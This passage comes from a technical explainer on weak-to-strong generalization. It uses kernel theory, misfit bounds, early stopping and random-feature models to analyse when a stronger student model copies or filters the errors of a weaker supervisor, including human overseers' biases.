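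A function with a short description can be very poorly aligned with a kernel. The parity function, for example, depends only on whether an even number of its d input bits are +1. Simon and colleagues considered kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, as in standard fully connected networks with random starting weights. When d is odd, learning parity with such a kernel to a squared error of ε takes at least 2^(d−1)(1 − √ε) labels. For 21 bits and an error of 0.25, that is 524,288 labels, a quarter of all possible inputs. Almost all of the kernel's other eigenfunctions of the same type come before parity in the learning order. A pretrained network that already had parity as a feature could learn the same function from a handful of labels.

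### From frozen features to whole networks

The theory applies directly to a linear head trained with squared error. To extend it to fine-tuning, theorists usually assume that the network's weights change very little.

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and θ₀ their values before fine-tuning. For small changes, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each weight changes. This is a linear head again. Its features are the entries of the gradient, one per weight, and its own weights are the changes θ − θ₀. The matching kernel, ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), is the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if a training step on one also changes the output for the other. The formulas for κ and learnability carry over with the tangent kernel's eigenvalues, as long as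 that kernel stays nearly fixed during training. The head then learns a correction to the pretrained model's outputs, so the function to expand is the difference between the labels and what the model already outputs.

The approximation becomes exact for some infinitely wide networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the random starting weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, each weight barely moves in training and the hidden features stay the same, but the many small changes together change the output a lot. Researchers call this the lazy regime. If the final layer's weights instead shrink in proportion to one over the width, the other weights have to move further to compensate, and the network learns new features, which is called the rich regime. Networks of ordinary size show the same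 contrast when experimenters scale their outputs up or down. Width alone therefore does not make a network behave like a kernel. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) likewise attributes the difference to the scale of the starting weights and the network's parametrization.

Many theorists consider the lazy regime a poor model of training from scratch. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that with a frozen kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects what it learns, and concludes that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning." The objection is weaker for fine-tuning, which starts from features the network has already learned.

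### Tests on language models

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning shows kernel behavior in RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. They said fine-tuning shows this behavior if the network's output changes almost linearly with its weights and the gradients stay close to their starting values. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 labeled examples per class.

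Regression with the tangent kernel came close to ordinary fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 consistently showed kernel behavior. On movie review sentiment with 16 labels per class, fine-tuning reached 89.0% and the kernel 88.3%. On sorting questions by type, the figures were 80.3% and 56.0%. The criteria for kernel behavior were fairly loose. A task passed the linearity test if the linearized model achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, so the approximation could miss a good part of the learning on some of the 8 tasks.

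How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the prompt. Malladi and colleagues turned each task into filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was" after a review and comparing the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". On tasks where the kernel was only 3 percentage points behind fine-tuning with such a prompt, it fell up to 16 points behind without one. They argue that a good prompt makes the task a special case of pretraining, so the model can nearly solve it already and its weights need to change only slightly. The prompt for classifying question types was just a colon, which gave the model little information about the task. If they are right, the kernel account should work best where a student can already answer most questions correctly, which is also where learning from a weaker supervisor looks most promising.

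More recent tests use larger models. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared tangent kernels before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two kernels differ only in scale. For Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the similarity was mostly above 0.99 after up to ten passes through the data on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks. These runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. When Wang and colleagues trained every weight on the financial task, the similarity was still at least 0.985 in all four models they tried.

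In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) measured the kernel of the hidden representations, which is the kernel that matters for a linear head. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the kernel's similarity to the original was above 0.95 on a set of yes-or-no questions and between 0.92 and 0.97 on harder science questions. Nearly all of the change on the science questions came in the first pass through the data. The weights had moved by only about 1%, but Kowsher and Chen caution that small changes in weights can in principle rotate a kernel. They describe the fixed kernel as a predictive but inexact model of fine-tuning.

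Developers can also push fine-tuning toward the lazy regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones. On movie-review sentiment, again with RoBERTa-base, the strongest penalty, compared with a very weak penalty, roughly halved the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation. It also lowered accuracy from about 92% to 89%. Moderate penalties reduced accuracy little or not at all, but they improved linearity less.

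High cosine similarity between two kernels is weaker evidence than it seems about which function a student learns, because the measure gives most of its weight to the largest eigenvalues. In the three-group example, suppose fine-tuning raised the eigenvalue of a single bottom eigenfunction from 0.001 to 0.1. With 100 labels, that eigenfunction's learnability would rise from 0.09 to about 0.91, yet the old and new kernels would have a cosine similarity of 0.996. Replacing all 1,000 bottom eigenfunctions with unrelated ones would leave the similarity at 0.999. If the supervisor's error pattern began as a bottom eigenfunction, fine-tuning could therefore make it easy to learn without the published tests detecting the change. Ruling that out would require tracking the learnability of e during training.

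### When the features change

The fixed-kernel account fails most clearly when training creates or strengthens the features a task needs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists this as the account's main shortcoming and notes that it often leads to overestimates of how many labels are needed. If the labels depend on only a few directions in a large input space, a network in the rich regime can find and amplify those directions. Theorists have proved that such networks can learn from fewer examples than kernel methods need.

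A small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, can memorize its training examples long before it starts to answer new ones correctly, a pattern called grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) follows several earlier accounts in describing this as a delayed shift from kernel-like training to feature learning. A kernel computed at the start of training would correctly describe the memorizing phase but not the later change.

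The labels g contain both f* and e, so feature learning can strengthen features that track the truth and features that track the supervisor's mistakes. In the confident-tone case, a representation might contain truth and tone but not their product. A linear head could then fit only part of e, but fine-tuning could learn the product from the mislabeled examples and fit e exactly.

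## Which of the supervisor's errors reach the student

A linear head learns the truth f* and the error pattern e separately, so the student's mistakes come from the part of e that it copies and the part of f* that it fails to learn.

Let ‖h‖² be the average of h(x)² over all inputs. The risk of a supervisor or a student is its average squared distance from the correct answers, so the supervisor's risk is ‖e‖². If all labels are 0 or 1, this is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

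### From the supervisor's error to the student's

Let T be the student's training procedure, which maps a labeling function to the function the student learns from it. T is linear if training on a weighted sum of two labelings gives the same weighted sum of the two learned functions. Li and Cai list the common cases: ordinary and ridge regression on frozen features, kernel ridge regression, and gradient descent that starts from zero weights and runs for a number of steps fixed in advance.

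A linear student learns Tg = Tf* + Te. Subtracting the truth gives its error:

Tg − f* = Te − (I − T)f*

Here I leaves a function unchanged, so (I − T)f* is the part of the truth that the student would miss even with correct labels. Te is what remains of the supervisor's error after training. Squaring and averaging gives the student's risk:

‖Te‖² + ‖(I − T)f*‖² − 2⟨Te, (I − T)f*⟩

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the average product of a and b.

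The formula is simplest for a student with unlimited labels and no ridge, which learns whichever function its features can express that comes closest to the labels. Its training procedure is an orthogonal projection P. A projection splits any function h into a part Ph that the features can express and a remainder Qh, with Q = I − P, that is uncorrelated with everything they can express. The last term of the risk is then zero, which leaves

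student's risk = A + ‖Pe‖², where A = ‖Qf*‖²

A is a floor set by the features, because no labels could teach this student the missing part of f*. The supervisor's risk splits in the same way, into ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖². The student's gain is the supervisor's risk minus its own:

gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

The student beats its supervisor exactly when its features miss more of the error than of the truth.

In the confident-tone case, the overseer mislabels 100 of 1,000 claims, so ‖e‖² is 0.1. If the student's features include a constant and the truth of the claim, but nothing about tone, the head can only learn the average label for true claims and for false claims. These averages are 1 and 0.2, because the overseer marks 100 of the 500 false claims as true. The head's output is therefore off by 0.2 on the false claims, which are half of the total, so ‖Pe‖² is 0.02 and the projection removes the other 0.08.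 With a cutoff of one half, the student classifies every claim correctly.

A tone feature makes the student worse. When all four combinations of truth t and tone c are equally common, the supervisor's error e has power 0.25, divided equally among the functions 1, t, c and tc. A head with features for the first three copies three quarters of that power and outputs ¾ + ¼t + ¼c. This equals 0.75 for a confident false claim, so the head still classifies every such claim as true. Its squared-error risk is 0.19, lower than the supervisor's 0.25, even though it corrects none of the supervisor's wrong verdicts.

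Most real training procedures are not projections, because a ridge penalty or a limited number of steps shrinks what the student learns. Li and Cai give a one-number example in which the correct answer is 1 and training halves every label. With correct labels, the student outputs 0.5 and has a risk of 0.25. If the supervisor wrongly answers 2, the student outputs 1 and has no error. The exaggerated label cancels the student's shrinkage, an effect captured by the third term of the risk formula. Li and Cai prove that this term is zero for every truth and error only if the training procedure is an orthogonal projection. For ridge regression, omitting the term can turn a predicted gain into a predicted loss.

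### Misfit and gain

The part of the error that a projection removes also appears as disagreement between the student and its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the average squared disagreement on new inputs the misfit. They assume that the student is able to express f* and that it finds the closest function to the supervisor's labels. Under those conditions they prove that

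student's risk ≤ supervisor's risk − misfit

The proof treats each function as a point and assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of its members. The trained student is the point in this set nearest to g, and f* is also in the set. The lines from the student to g and to f* must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from the student toward f* would reach a point in the set that is closer to g. Because the angle is at least 90 degrees, the squared distance from g to f*, which is the supervisor's risk, is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to g and to f*.

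If the student can express f*, the angle for an unrestricted linear head is 90 degrees, so the gain and the misfit both equal ‖Qe‖². This result is attractive because misfit can be measured without correct labels. Otherwise, the misfit is ‖Qf* + Qe‖², which includes the part of f* that the student cannot represent. For instance, if the supervisor makes no errors, the misfit is A and the student is worse than its supervisor by A.

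Charikar and colleagues found both patterns in simulations. When two-layer networks supervised eight-layer ones on 100 regression tasks, the student's gain over its supervisor almost exactly equaled the misfit, or how much the two disagreed. When they swapped the roles, the misfit instead matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor. They saw the same reversal without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the smaller network had learned the better features. Disagreement with the supervisor is therefore a good sign only when the student's features are known to suit the task.

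They also tested the result on real molecules, using a pretrained chemistry model as the student and eight much smaller models as supervisors. To choose among the eight resulting students, they ranked them by the supervisor's risk minus the misfit. For predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fats, the top-ranked student had the lowest risk. However, all eight risks exceeded the theoretical limit, by 0.04 to 0.17 on values of about 1.1. A second theorem allows for this when the student's features only approximate the target or labels are limited. The allowance for limited labels shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

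Classifiers output probabilities and usually train on cross-entropy, which penalizes low probability on the labeled class, rather than on squared error. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the inequality to this case with two changes to ordinary training. First, they measure misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions it compares. Ordinary training puts the supervisor's probabilities first, but their theorem requires the student's to be first. Second, the theorem requires the student's functions to form a convex set. An average of two logistic heads is generally not a logistic head, so they train a weighted mixture of heads, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of heads grows. In their experiments, the gain followed the misfit closely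 with about 100 heads. The theorem does not cover a single head trained in the usual way.

### The three groups with a faulty supervisor

The kernel with three groups of eigenfunctions shows what happens between full copying and complete filtering. Let f* be the top eigenfunction, with power 1. The supervisor adds an error of power 0.4 in either one of the ten middle eigenfunctions or one of the 1,000 bottom ones. The supervisor's risk is 0.4 in both cases.

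With a limited number of labels, the training procedure T depends on which inputs the sample contains. On average it multiplies each coefficient of g by that eigenfunction's learnability L_i, but the learned coefficients vary from sample to sample. The formulas of Simon and colleagues for the mean and variance of these coefficients combine to give

student's risk = Σ_i (L_i g_i − f*_i)² + γM

where g_i and f*_i are the coefficients of g and f*. The first term is systematic, since it compares the average student with the truth. The second is the sampling variance. M is the expected misfit on new inputs, and γ = Σ_i L_i²/n is the quantity that appeared earlier in the error formula.

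Take the bottom error with 100 labels. The learnabilities are 0.99, 0.91 and 0.09, which gives a γ of about 0.173. The systematic part is 0.01² + 0.09² × 0.4, or about 0.003. The misfit is what the student fails to learn of g, increased by the factor 1/(1 − γ):

M = (0.01² + 0.91² × 0.4)/(1 − 0.173) ≈ 0.40

Multiplying by γ gives a sampling variance of 0.07. The other rows of the table use the same calculation.

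| Labels | Location of the error | Systematic part | Sampling variance | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Middle | 0.102 | 0.074 | 0.18 |
| 5 | Bottom | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.19 |
| 100 | Middle | 0.330 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 100 | Bottom | 0.003 | 0.069 | 0.07 |
| 800 | Middle | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.40 |
| 800 | Bottom | 0.249 | 0.068 | 0.32 |

With 5 labels, the location of the error hardly matters. More than half of the student's risk comes from having so few examples, since even 5 correct labels would leave a risk of 0.11. With 100 labels, the student eliminates 82% of the supervisor's risk if the error is at the bottom but only 17% if it is in the middle. With 800 labels, most of that difference disappears.

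With 100 labels and a bottom error, nearly all of the student's risk is sampling variance. The head fits traces of the supervisor's error with other eigenfunctions, which vary with the sample. Averaging the outputs of many students trained on separate samples would remove this variance and leave a risk of about 0.003. Averaging would hardly help with a middle error, because every student copies the same mistake.

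Sampling variance also weakens the link between misfit and gain. With 100 labels and a bottom error, the misfit is 0.40 but the gain is 0.33. Random variation increases both the student's disagreement with the supervisor and its distance from the truth, so misfit overestimates the student's gain.

Wu and colleagues find a similar split when they analyze students trained by stochastic gradient descent. The student reproduces the supervisor's error in directions it has already learned and reduces it in the others. They divide the total error into a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on by the supervisor, and error from the student's unfinished training.

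Filtering can change how fast the student's risk falls as the data grow. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies supervisors and students that fit ridge regressions to randomly chosen features. In some regimes, the student's risk falls at the best rate any method can guarantee, even though the supervisor's risk does not fall with more data.

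### Errors that the student fits but does not repeat

The head in the three-group example is trained without a ridge penalty and has more features than labels, so it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. But with 100 labels and a bottom error, it repeats almost none of the supervisor's error on new inputs. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) explain when this happens and where the supervisor's errors come from.

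In their model, the supervisor is a linear head on its own representation, trained on correct labels. Its errors arise because its features cannot capture all of f*. The student then trains on the supervisor's outputs for new inputs. Let y be the list of correct answers for the student's n training inputs. Xue and colleagues define P_w as a table of numbers that, when applied to y, keeps what the supervisor can learn (w stands for "weak"). P_s does the same for the student (s stands for "strong"). Both are soft projections of the form

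P = (K/n)(K/n + rI)⁻¹

Here K is the matrix of similarities between training inputs, calculated only from the main features, meaning those whose statistics can be estimated reliably from the sample. The number r combines the explicit ridge with the extra ridge that the remaining features create.

Their theorem compares a student trained on the supervisor's labels with an identical student trained on correct ones. With large samples, the average squared difference between the two on new inputs is approximately

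‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²/n

In this formula the double bars denote the sum of squares over the list. (I − P_w)y is the part of the correct answers that the supervisor cannot learn, which is the supervisor's error with the sign reversed. Applying P_s keeps the part that the student can learn. The formula is a version of ‖Pe‖² for an error that results entirely from gaps in the supervisor's features. Since P_s(I − P_w) doesn't involve y, its size can also predict, without labels, how well a student will do.

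According to this theorem, the harm comes from the student's ability to learn things the supervisor cannot, which is also the reason for using a strong student. If the supervisor's labels leave out part of the truth, a student with features for that part learns from the labels that it is absent. The student cannot copy errors the supervisor makes by relying on irrelevant features that the student lacks.

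A worked example from Xue and colleagues contains both kinds of error. The correct answer y varies across inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor has one useful feature, which mixes y with an unrelated quantity ζ that has the same distribution:

q = √0.6 y + √0.4 ζ

The student has a feature equal to y. Both models also have a very large number of tiny random features.

1. Trained on correct labels, the supervisor gives q its best weight, √0.6, and outputs g = 0.6y + 0.49ζ.
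2. Its error pattern is e = −0.4y + 0.49ζ. The two parts have powers of 0.16 and 0.24, for a risk of 0.40.
3. The student has a feature for y but none for ζ, so it learns to output 0.6y on new inputs. Its risk is 0.16.

The student copies the supervisor's understatement of y but not the error due to ζ. Whether the understatement matters depends on how the answers are used. If only the sign of y counts, the student is always right, because its output, 0.6y, has the same sign as y, while the supervisor gets the sign wrong on about 22% of inputs.

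During training, however, the student fits the supervisor's labels almost perfectly, including ζ, by using the tiny random features, whose number far exceeds the square of the number of training examples. Each training input has its own combination of these features, nearly at right angles to every other input's, so the head can adjust its output for one training example without affecting the others. These adjustments have almost no effect on a new input. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Xue and colleagues contrast it with earlier theories in which a student corrects its supervisor only by failing to fit the wrong labels.

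A student can therefore reproduce its supervisor's training labels without learning the supervisor's rule, and only testing on new inputs can reveal the difference. But fitting the training labels can be harmful. The student also fits the error −0.4y, which lies along one of its main features, so it repeats the error on every new input.

The theorem covers a narrower class of supervisors than the general identity. A supervisor who is swayed by a confident tone may know what makes a claim true and still have a habit that overrides this knowledge. A gap in a linear model trained on correct labels doesn't describe that habit. For such a supervisor, ‖Pe‖² still applies, but e has to come from evidence about the supervisor's mistakes.

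### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

If the student filters some errors and copies others, the supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine how good the student will be. Li and Cai illustrate this with a student whose features can express one direction but not a second, independent one. The truth has power 2 in the second direction, so the student's risk is at least 2 whatever labels it is trained on.

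They compare two pairs of supervisors. Each pair consists of a supervisor with a risk of 8 and another with a risk of 2, and each supervisor's error lies entirely in one direction. The pairs differ only in which error the student can express. The identity gives the student's risk for each supervisor:

| Pair | Supervisor's risk | Can the student express the error? | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
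| Large error filtered | 8 | No | 2 |
| Large error filtered | 2 | Yes | 4 |
| Large error copied | 8 | Yes | 10 |
| Large error copied | 2 | No | 2 |

The pairs of supervisors have the same average risk, 5, and the same error spectrum, with an average power of 4 in the stronger of the two directions and 1 in the weaker. But the students' average risk is 3 when they filter out the large error and 6 when they copy it. In the filtered pair, the much less accurate supervisor produces the better student.

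The student's risk depends on how the supervisors' errors relate to the student's features, and unlabeled data cannot fully reveal this relationship. Li and Cai prove that even knowing the size of every supervisor's error and every correlation between their errors does not determine the student's risk, provided the student's features both include and omit enough independent directions. For a supervisor with error e, the risk can be anything from A to A + ‖e‖².

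The same problem affects developers who combine several supervisors. In the filtered pair, the most accurate weighted average of the two supervisors' labels gives 20% of the weight to the less accurate supervisor, which has a risk of 8. The combined labels have a risk of 1.6, lower than either supervisor's, but a student trained on them has a risk of 3.28. Training on the less accurate supervisor alone would give the student a risk of 2. For a projection, another supervisor helps if the part of its error that the student copies offsets the errors the student already copies from the others. Two supervisors with opposite biases can help the student even if neither is very accurate.

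A supervisor's accuracy is some guide to its value to the student, but a weaker one when its errors are structured. In a simulation by Li and Cai with errors spread evenly over all directions, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the errors had more structure, the correlation fell to 0.34. The systematic human biases that matter for alignment are structured errors. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show how often the two rankings differ among real supervisors.

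### A student with better-aligned regularization

A student that can express all of the supervisor's errors may still filter them if its regularization penalizes those errors more heavily than the truth. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes a case in which this determines whether the student outperforms the supervisor. The supervisor learns a weighted sum of many independent input features by ridge regression on noisy but unbiased labels. The student then trains on the supervisor's answers for new inputs.

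If the student also uses ordinary ridge regression, it shrinks the truth and the supervisor's error alike, because every direction in the input space has the same eigenvalue. This shrinkage helps only if the supervisor's ridge penalty was too small and it learned too much noise. Moniri and Hassani prove that such a student cannot beat a supervisor whose ridge penalty was already optimal.

They then make the student's penalty much lighter along one direction, whose correlation with the target is ρ. This is equivalent to giving the student a pretrained feature with a large scale in that direction, and therefore a large eigenvalue. In the limit of many inputs and features, the difference between the two models' risks becomes

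student's risk − supervisor's risk = Δ − ρ²D

where Δ is the difference with ordinary ridge regression and D is never negative. Better alignment therefore always helps the student or leaves it unchanged. In simulations with 500 input features and a supervisor with the best possible ridge, students with weak alignment never beat the supervisor. Students with stronger alignment did, for some settings of their own ridge.

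The student's advantage comes from the difference in eigenvalues. Most of the truth lies along the feature with the large eigenvalue, so the student keeps it, while most of the supervisor's random error lies in the other 499 directions, where the penalty is heavier. The student saw no correct labels during this training, so its advantage came entirely from features that already pointed toward the answer.

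A large feature for a confident tone in the student would preserve an overseer's bias toward that tone in the same way. The errors of Moniri and Hassani's supervisor come from noisy labels and its own ridge regularization, so they don't especially tend to line up with a misleading feature of the student, though a person's errors might.

### What the linear account leaves out

In the linear account, the student's features and training settings stay the same whatever the labels. How much of an error reaches the student therefore does not depend on the true labels, and two supervisors' errors pass through training without affecting each other. Li and Cai point out that this condition is easy to break. Choosing a new ridge penalty or stopping time for each supervisor makes the procedure nonlinear, even with frozen features. If the student starts from a pretrained model's outputs instead of from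 zero, the account needs an extra term for that starting point.

The formulas also average over the student's training distribution. For the human simulator, e is zero on every training input, so the identity predicts no copied error, but it doesn't rule out copied error on later inputs where the simulator is wrong.

Moniri and Hassani note that Burns and colleagues got substantially stronger results by fine-tuning the features than by training only a linear head. They offer one possible explanation, using a nonlinear model in which a task has an easy component and a hard one, each depending on a single direction in the input. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, where vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the task, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful in many tasks.

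The supervisor in this model is a two-layer network with random starting weights, and it learns only the easy direction from one large batch of training. The student's hidden layer already contains the hard direction from pretraining. After a single gradient step on the supervisor's labels, the student's hidden weights align with both directions. By contrast, a linear head trained to completion on the same labels would learn to give the hard component no weight, because the labels contain no trace of it. The head would then copy the supervisor's omission, which is the kind of error that Xue and colleagues' formula describes.

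The result for the nonlinear student is about the directions in its hidden layer, so it does not by itself show that the student's answers are more accurate than its supervisor's. It also depends on brief training. Moniri and Hassani caution that longer training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard direction.

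## How training length, label count and regularization shift the balance

A student that can represent g and trains long enough on enough labels ends up computing g. In the kernel formulas, κ falls to zero as labels accumulate, the learnability of every eigenfunction with a positive eigenvalue rises to 1, and the student recovers all of f* and e. It then agrees with its supervisor on every input, so its PGR is zero. If the features favor f*, the student learns f* sooner or from fewer labels, but this advantage eventually disappears. Developers can benefit from it only by limiting what the student learns, whether by stopping training early, using fewer labels or penalizing large weights.

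### Early stopping as a filter

Consider a linear head that starts with zero weights and trains on an unlimited supply of labels. Its steps are so small that training becomes a continuous process, called gradient flow. Let f be the function the head computes at time t. Gradient flow on half the average squared misfit changes the weights at the rate E_x′[(g(x′) − f(x′))φ(x′)]. Taking the inner product with φ(x) gives the rate at which the output changes:

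df(x)/dt = E_x′[K(x, x′)(g(x′) − f(x′))]

The kernel only rescales its eigenfunctions, so this equation splits into a separate one for each of them. If g_i is the supervisor's coefficient for eigenfunction i and c_i is the student's, then dc_i/dt = λ_i(g_i − c_i). The gap between the two closes at a rate proportional to its size, which gives

c_i(t) = (1 − e^(−λ_i t)) g_i

The student has learned 63% of the coefficient on eigenfunction i by time 1/λ_i and 99% by time 5/λ_i. If training stops at time t, the student has therefore learned nearly all of the coefficient on eigenfunctions with eigenvalues well above 1/t and little of it on those with eigenvalues well below 1/t.

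Suppose f* is one eigenfunction with power 1 and e is another with power 0.4, so the supervisor's risk is 0.4. One has an eigenvalue of 1 and the other 0.01.

| Training time | Learned at λ = 1 | Learned at λ = 0.01 | Student's risk if f* has λ = 1 | Student's risk if e has λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.001 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
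| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Early stopping helps only when the target f* has a larger eigenvalue than the supervisor's error e. In that case, a student stopped at time 5 has learned the target and almost none of the error. If e has the larger eigenvalue, the student never beats its supervisor, no matter when training stops.

A ridge penalty has a similar effect to early stopping. With unlimited labels and a penalty of r per label, the student learns the fraction λ_i/(λ_i + r) of each coefficient. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, review work that matches a stopping time t to a ridge of 1/t. The two methods then have risks within a constant factor of each other, although the best stopping time and the best ridge need not perform equally well. In the example, the ridge that matches time 5 is 0.2. With this ridge, the student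 learns the same 5% of the slow eigenfunction but only 83% of the fast one, so early stopping separates the two more cleanly. Li and Cai also cover spectral cut-off, which keeps only the eigenfunctions above a chosen eigenvalue.

A fine-tuned model starts from its pretrained outputs instead of from zero. If the starting function has coefficients b_i, the formula gains a term:

c_i(t) = (1 − e^(−λ_i t)) g_i + e^(−λ_i t) b_i

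Brief training leaves the model's original answers mostly intact along the eigenfunctions it learns slowly, which helps if those answers were good. In simulations, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) varied the quality of the student's starting point. Students that started at a quality of 0.1 could not beat their supervisor, while those that started at 0.7 or above quickly reached a lower error than the supervisor's. With prolonged fine-tuning, they then fitted the supervisor's systematic errors and lost this advantage.

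### A wide student and a narrow supervisor

The example above assumes that the supervisor's error lies in a slow eigenfunction. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where this happens without pretraining. The supervisor and student are two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer, so training adjusts only the output weights. The student is stronger only because it has more hidden units, and it can beat its supervisor because training stops early.

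Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived the student's error at every stopping time and for any target. The networks compute

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i w_i σ(u_i·x)

where m is the number of hidden units, each u_i is a random vector, w_i is a trainable weight, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions. The supervisor has the best possible output weights for the true labels, so all its error comes from having too few units. The student has infinitely many units and trains by gradient flow from zero on the supervisor's outputs, so it learns the fraction 1 − e^(−λ_i t) of each coefficient.

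The supervisor's width determines a threshold ν through

Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + ν) = m

This has the same form as the equation for κ without a ridge, with hidden units in place of labels. If f* is a single eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ and power 1, the supervisor's risk is ε = ν/(λ + ν), and it has two sources:

- **Understatement.** Averaged over random choices of hidden units, the supervisor gives the target a coefficient of 1 − ε instead of 1. This contributes ε² to the risk.
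- **Stray patterns.** The remaining ε(1 − ε) depends on which hidden units the supervisor happens to have. It spreads over many eigenfunctions, mostly those with eigenvalues near ν, at the edge of what the supervisor can represent.

If the supervisor's risk is 0.01, understatement accounts for 0.0001 of it and stray patterns for 0.0099. If λ is far above ν, training can stop after the student has learned the target but before it learns the stray patterns. The student then inherits the understatement but almost none of the other error, so its risk is about 0.0001, the square of the supervisor's.

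Oliveira and Paquette prove that no stopping time can bring the student's risk below the square of the supervisor's, for any activation function, input distribution or target. If the supervisor misses half of the target's power, the student must miss at least a quarter. In the worked example from Xue and colleagues, the supervisor's risk is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16, which is the square of 0.40. That student still had the right sign on every input, so a limit on squared error does not necessarily limit accuracy.

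The stray patterns vary randomly between supervisors, but for any given supervisor they are a fixed function of the input, and more labels would make them clearer. The student can therefore filter out a systematic error if it learns the error slowly.

How long the student can safely train depends on the target. On a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the higher-dimensional relatives of waves on a circle, and those of higher degree vary more rapidly. An eigenfunction of degree k has an eigenvalue of about d^−(k+1), so each additional degree takes about d times as long to learn. ReLU networks have no eigenfunctions of odd degree above 1. For a target of degree 2 and a supervisor with d⁵ hidden units, the supervisor's risk is about d⁻³. The values in the table are approximate and omit constant and logarithmic factors.

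| Highest degree the student has time to learn | Training time | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d² | 1 |
| 2 | d³ | d⁻⁶ |
| 4 | d⁵ | d⁻⁵ |
| 6 | d⁷ | d⁻³ |

A student that stops at degree 2 gets the full quadratic improvement. One that continues to degree 4 picks up some of the stray patterns, and one that continues to degree 6 does no better than its supervisor.

Real targets are likely to mix easy and hard components, which may need different stopping times. Suppose the target also has a small degree-4 component with power about d⁻⁵. To learn it, the student must train long enough to also copy the supervisor's degree-4 errors, so the lowest risk it can reach is about d⁻⁵ instead of d⁻⁶. The student does worse if the supervisor has only d³ units and the degree-4 component has power about 1/d. The supervisor cannot represent that component, so its labels contain almost no information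 about it, and the student improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor.

Medvedev and colleagues had already proved that such limits apply to a broad class of learning rules, including students with pretrained features. In these models, the student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does, and a supervisor barely better than chance cannot produce a student with a small error. Oliveira and Paquette show that a student can reach the quadratic limit, and they identify the stopping times at which it does.

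The formulas assume that the random features behave like Gaussian variables, and simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input dimensions matched them closely. A bigger difference between this model and human oversight is where the supervisor's errors come from. In the model, a supervisor with too few hidden units makes errors in eigenfunctions that the student learns slowly. Errors caused by a person's preference for confident wording need not fall in those eigenfunctions, since a pretrained student might have a large feature for tone and learn the preference quickly.

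### How much to learn from the labels

With a finite dataset, the number of labels also limits the student. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues study stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, so training longer means using more labels. They call the student's filtering of the supervisor's noise "spectral denoising". The student's risk is lowest at an intermediate number of labels, which balances the noise it copies in the directions it has learned against the noise that leaks through in the others. In their calculations for tasks spanning 1 to 50 directions, the best result came partway through training, and early stopping mattered most for tasks with few directions.

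These gains require a supervisor that can represent the task. If the supervisor lacks features for part of f*, the student copies the omission even with unlimited data, and early stopping cannot undo this. In the simplest case, the missing part is a single eigenfunction of the student's kernel. A head that starts from zero gives it no weight at first, and training on the supervisor's labels never adds any. A pretrained model that already gives good answers could do better, because it starts with some of the missing part.

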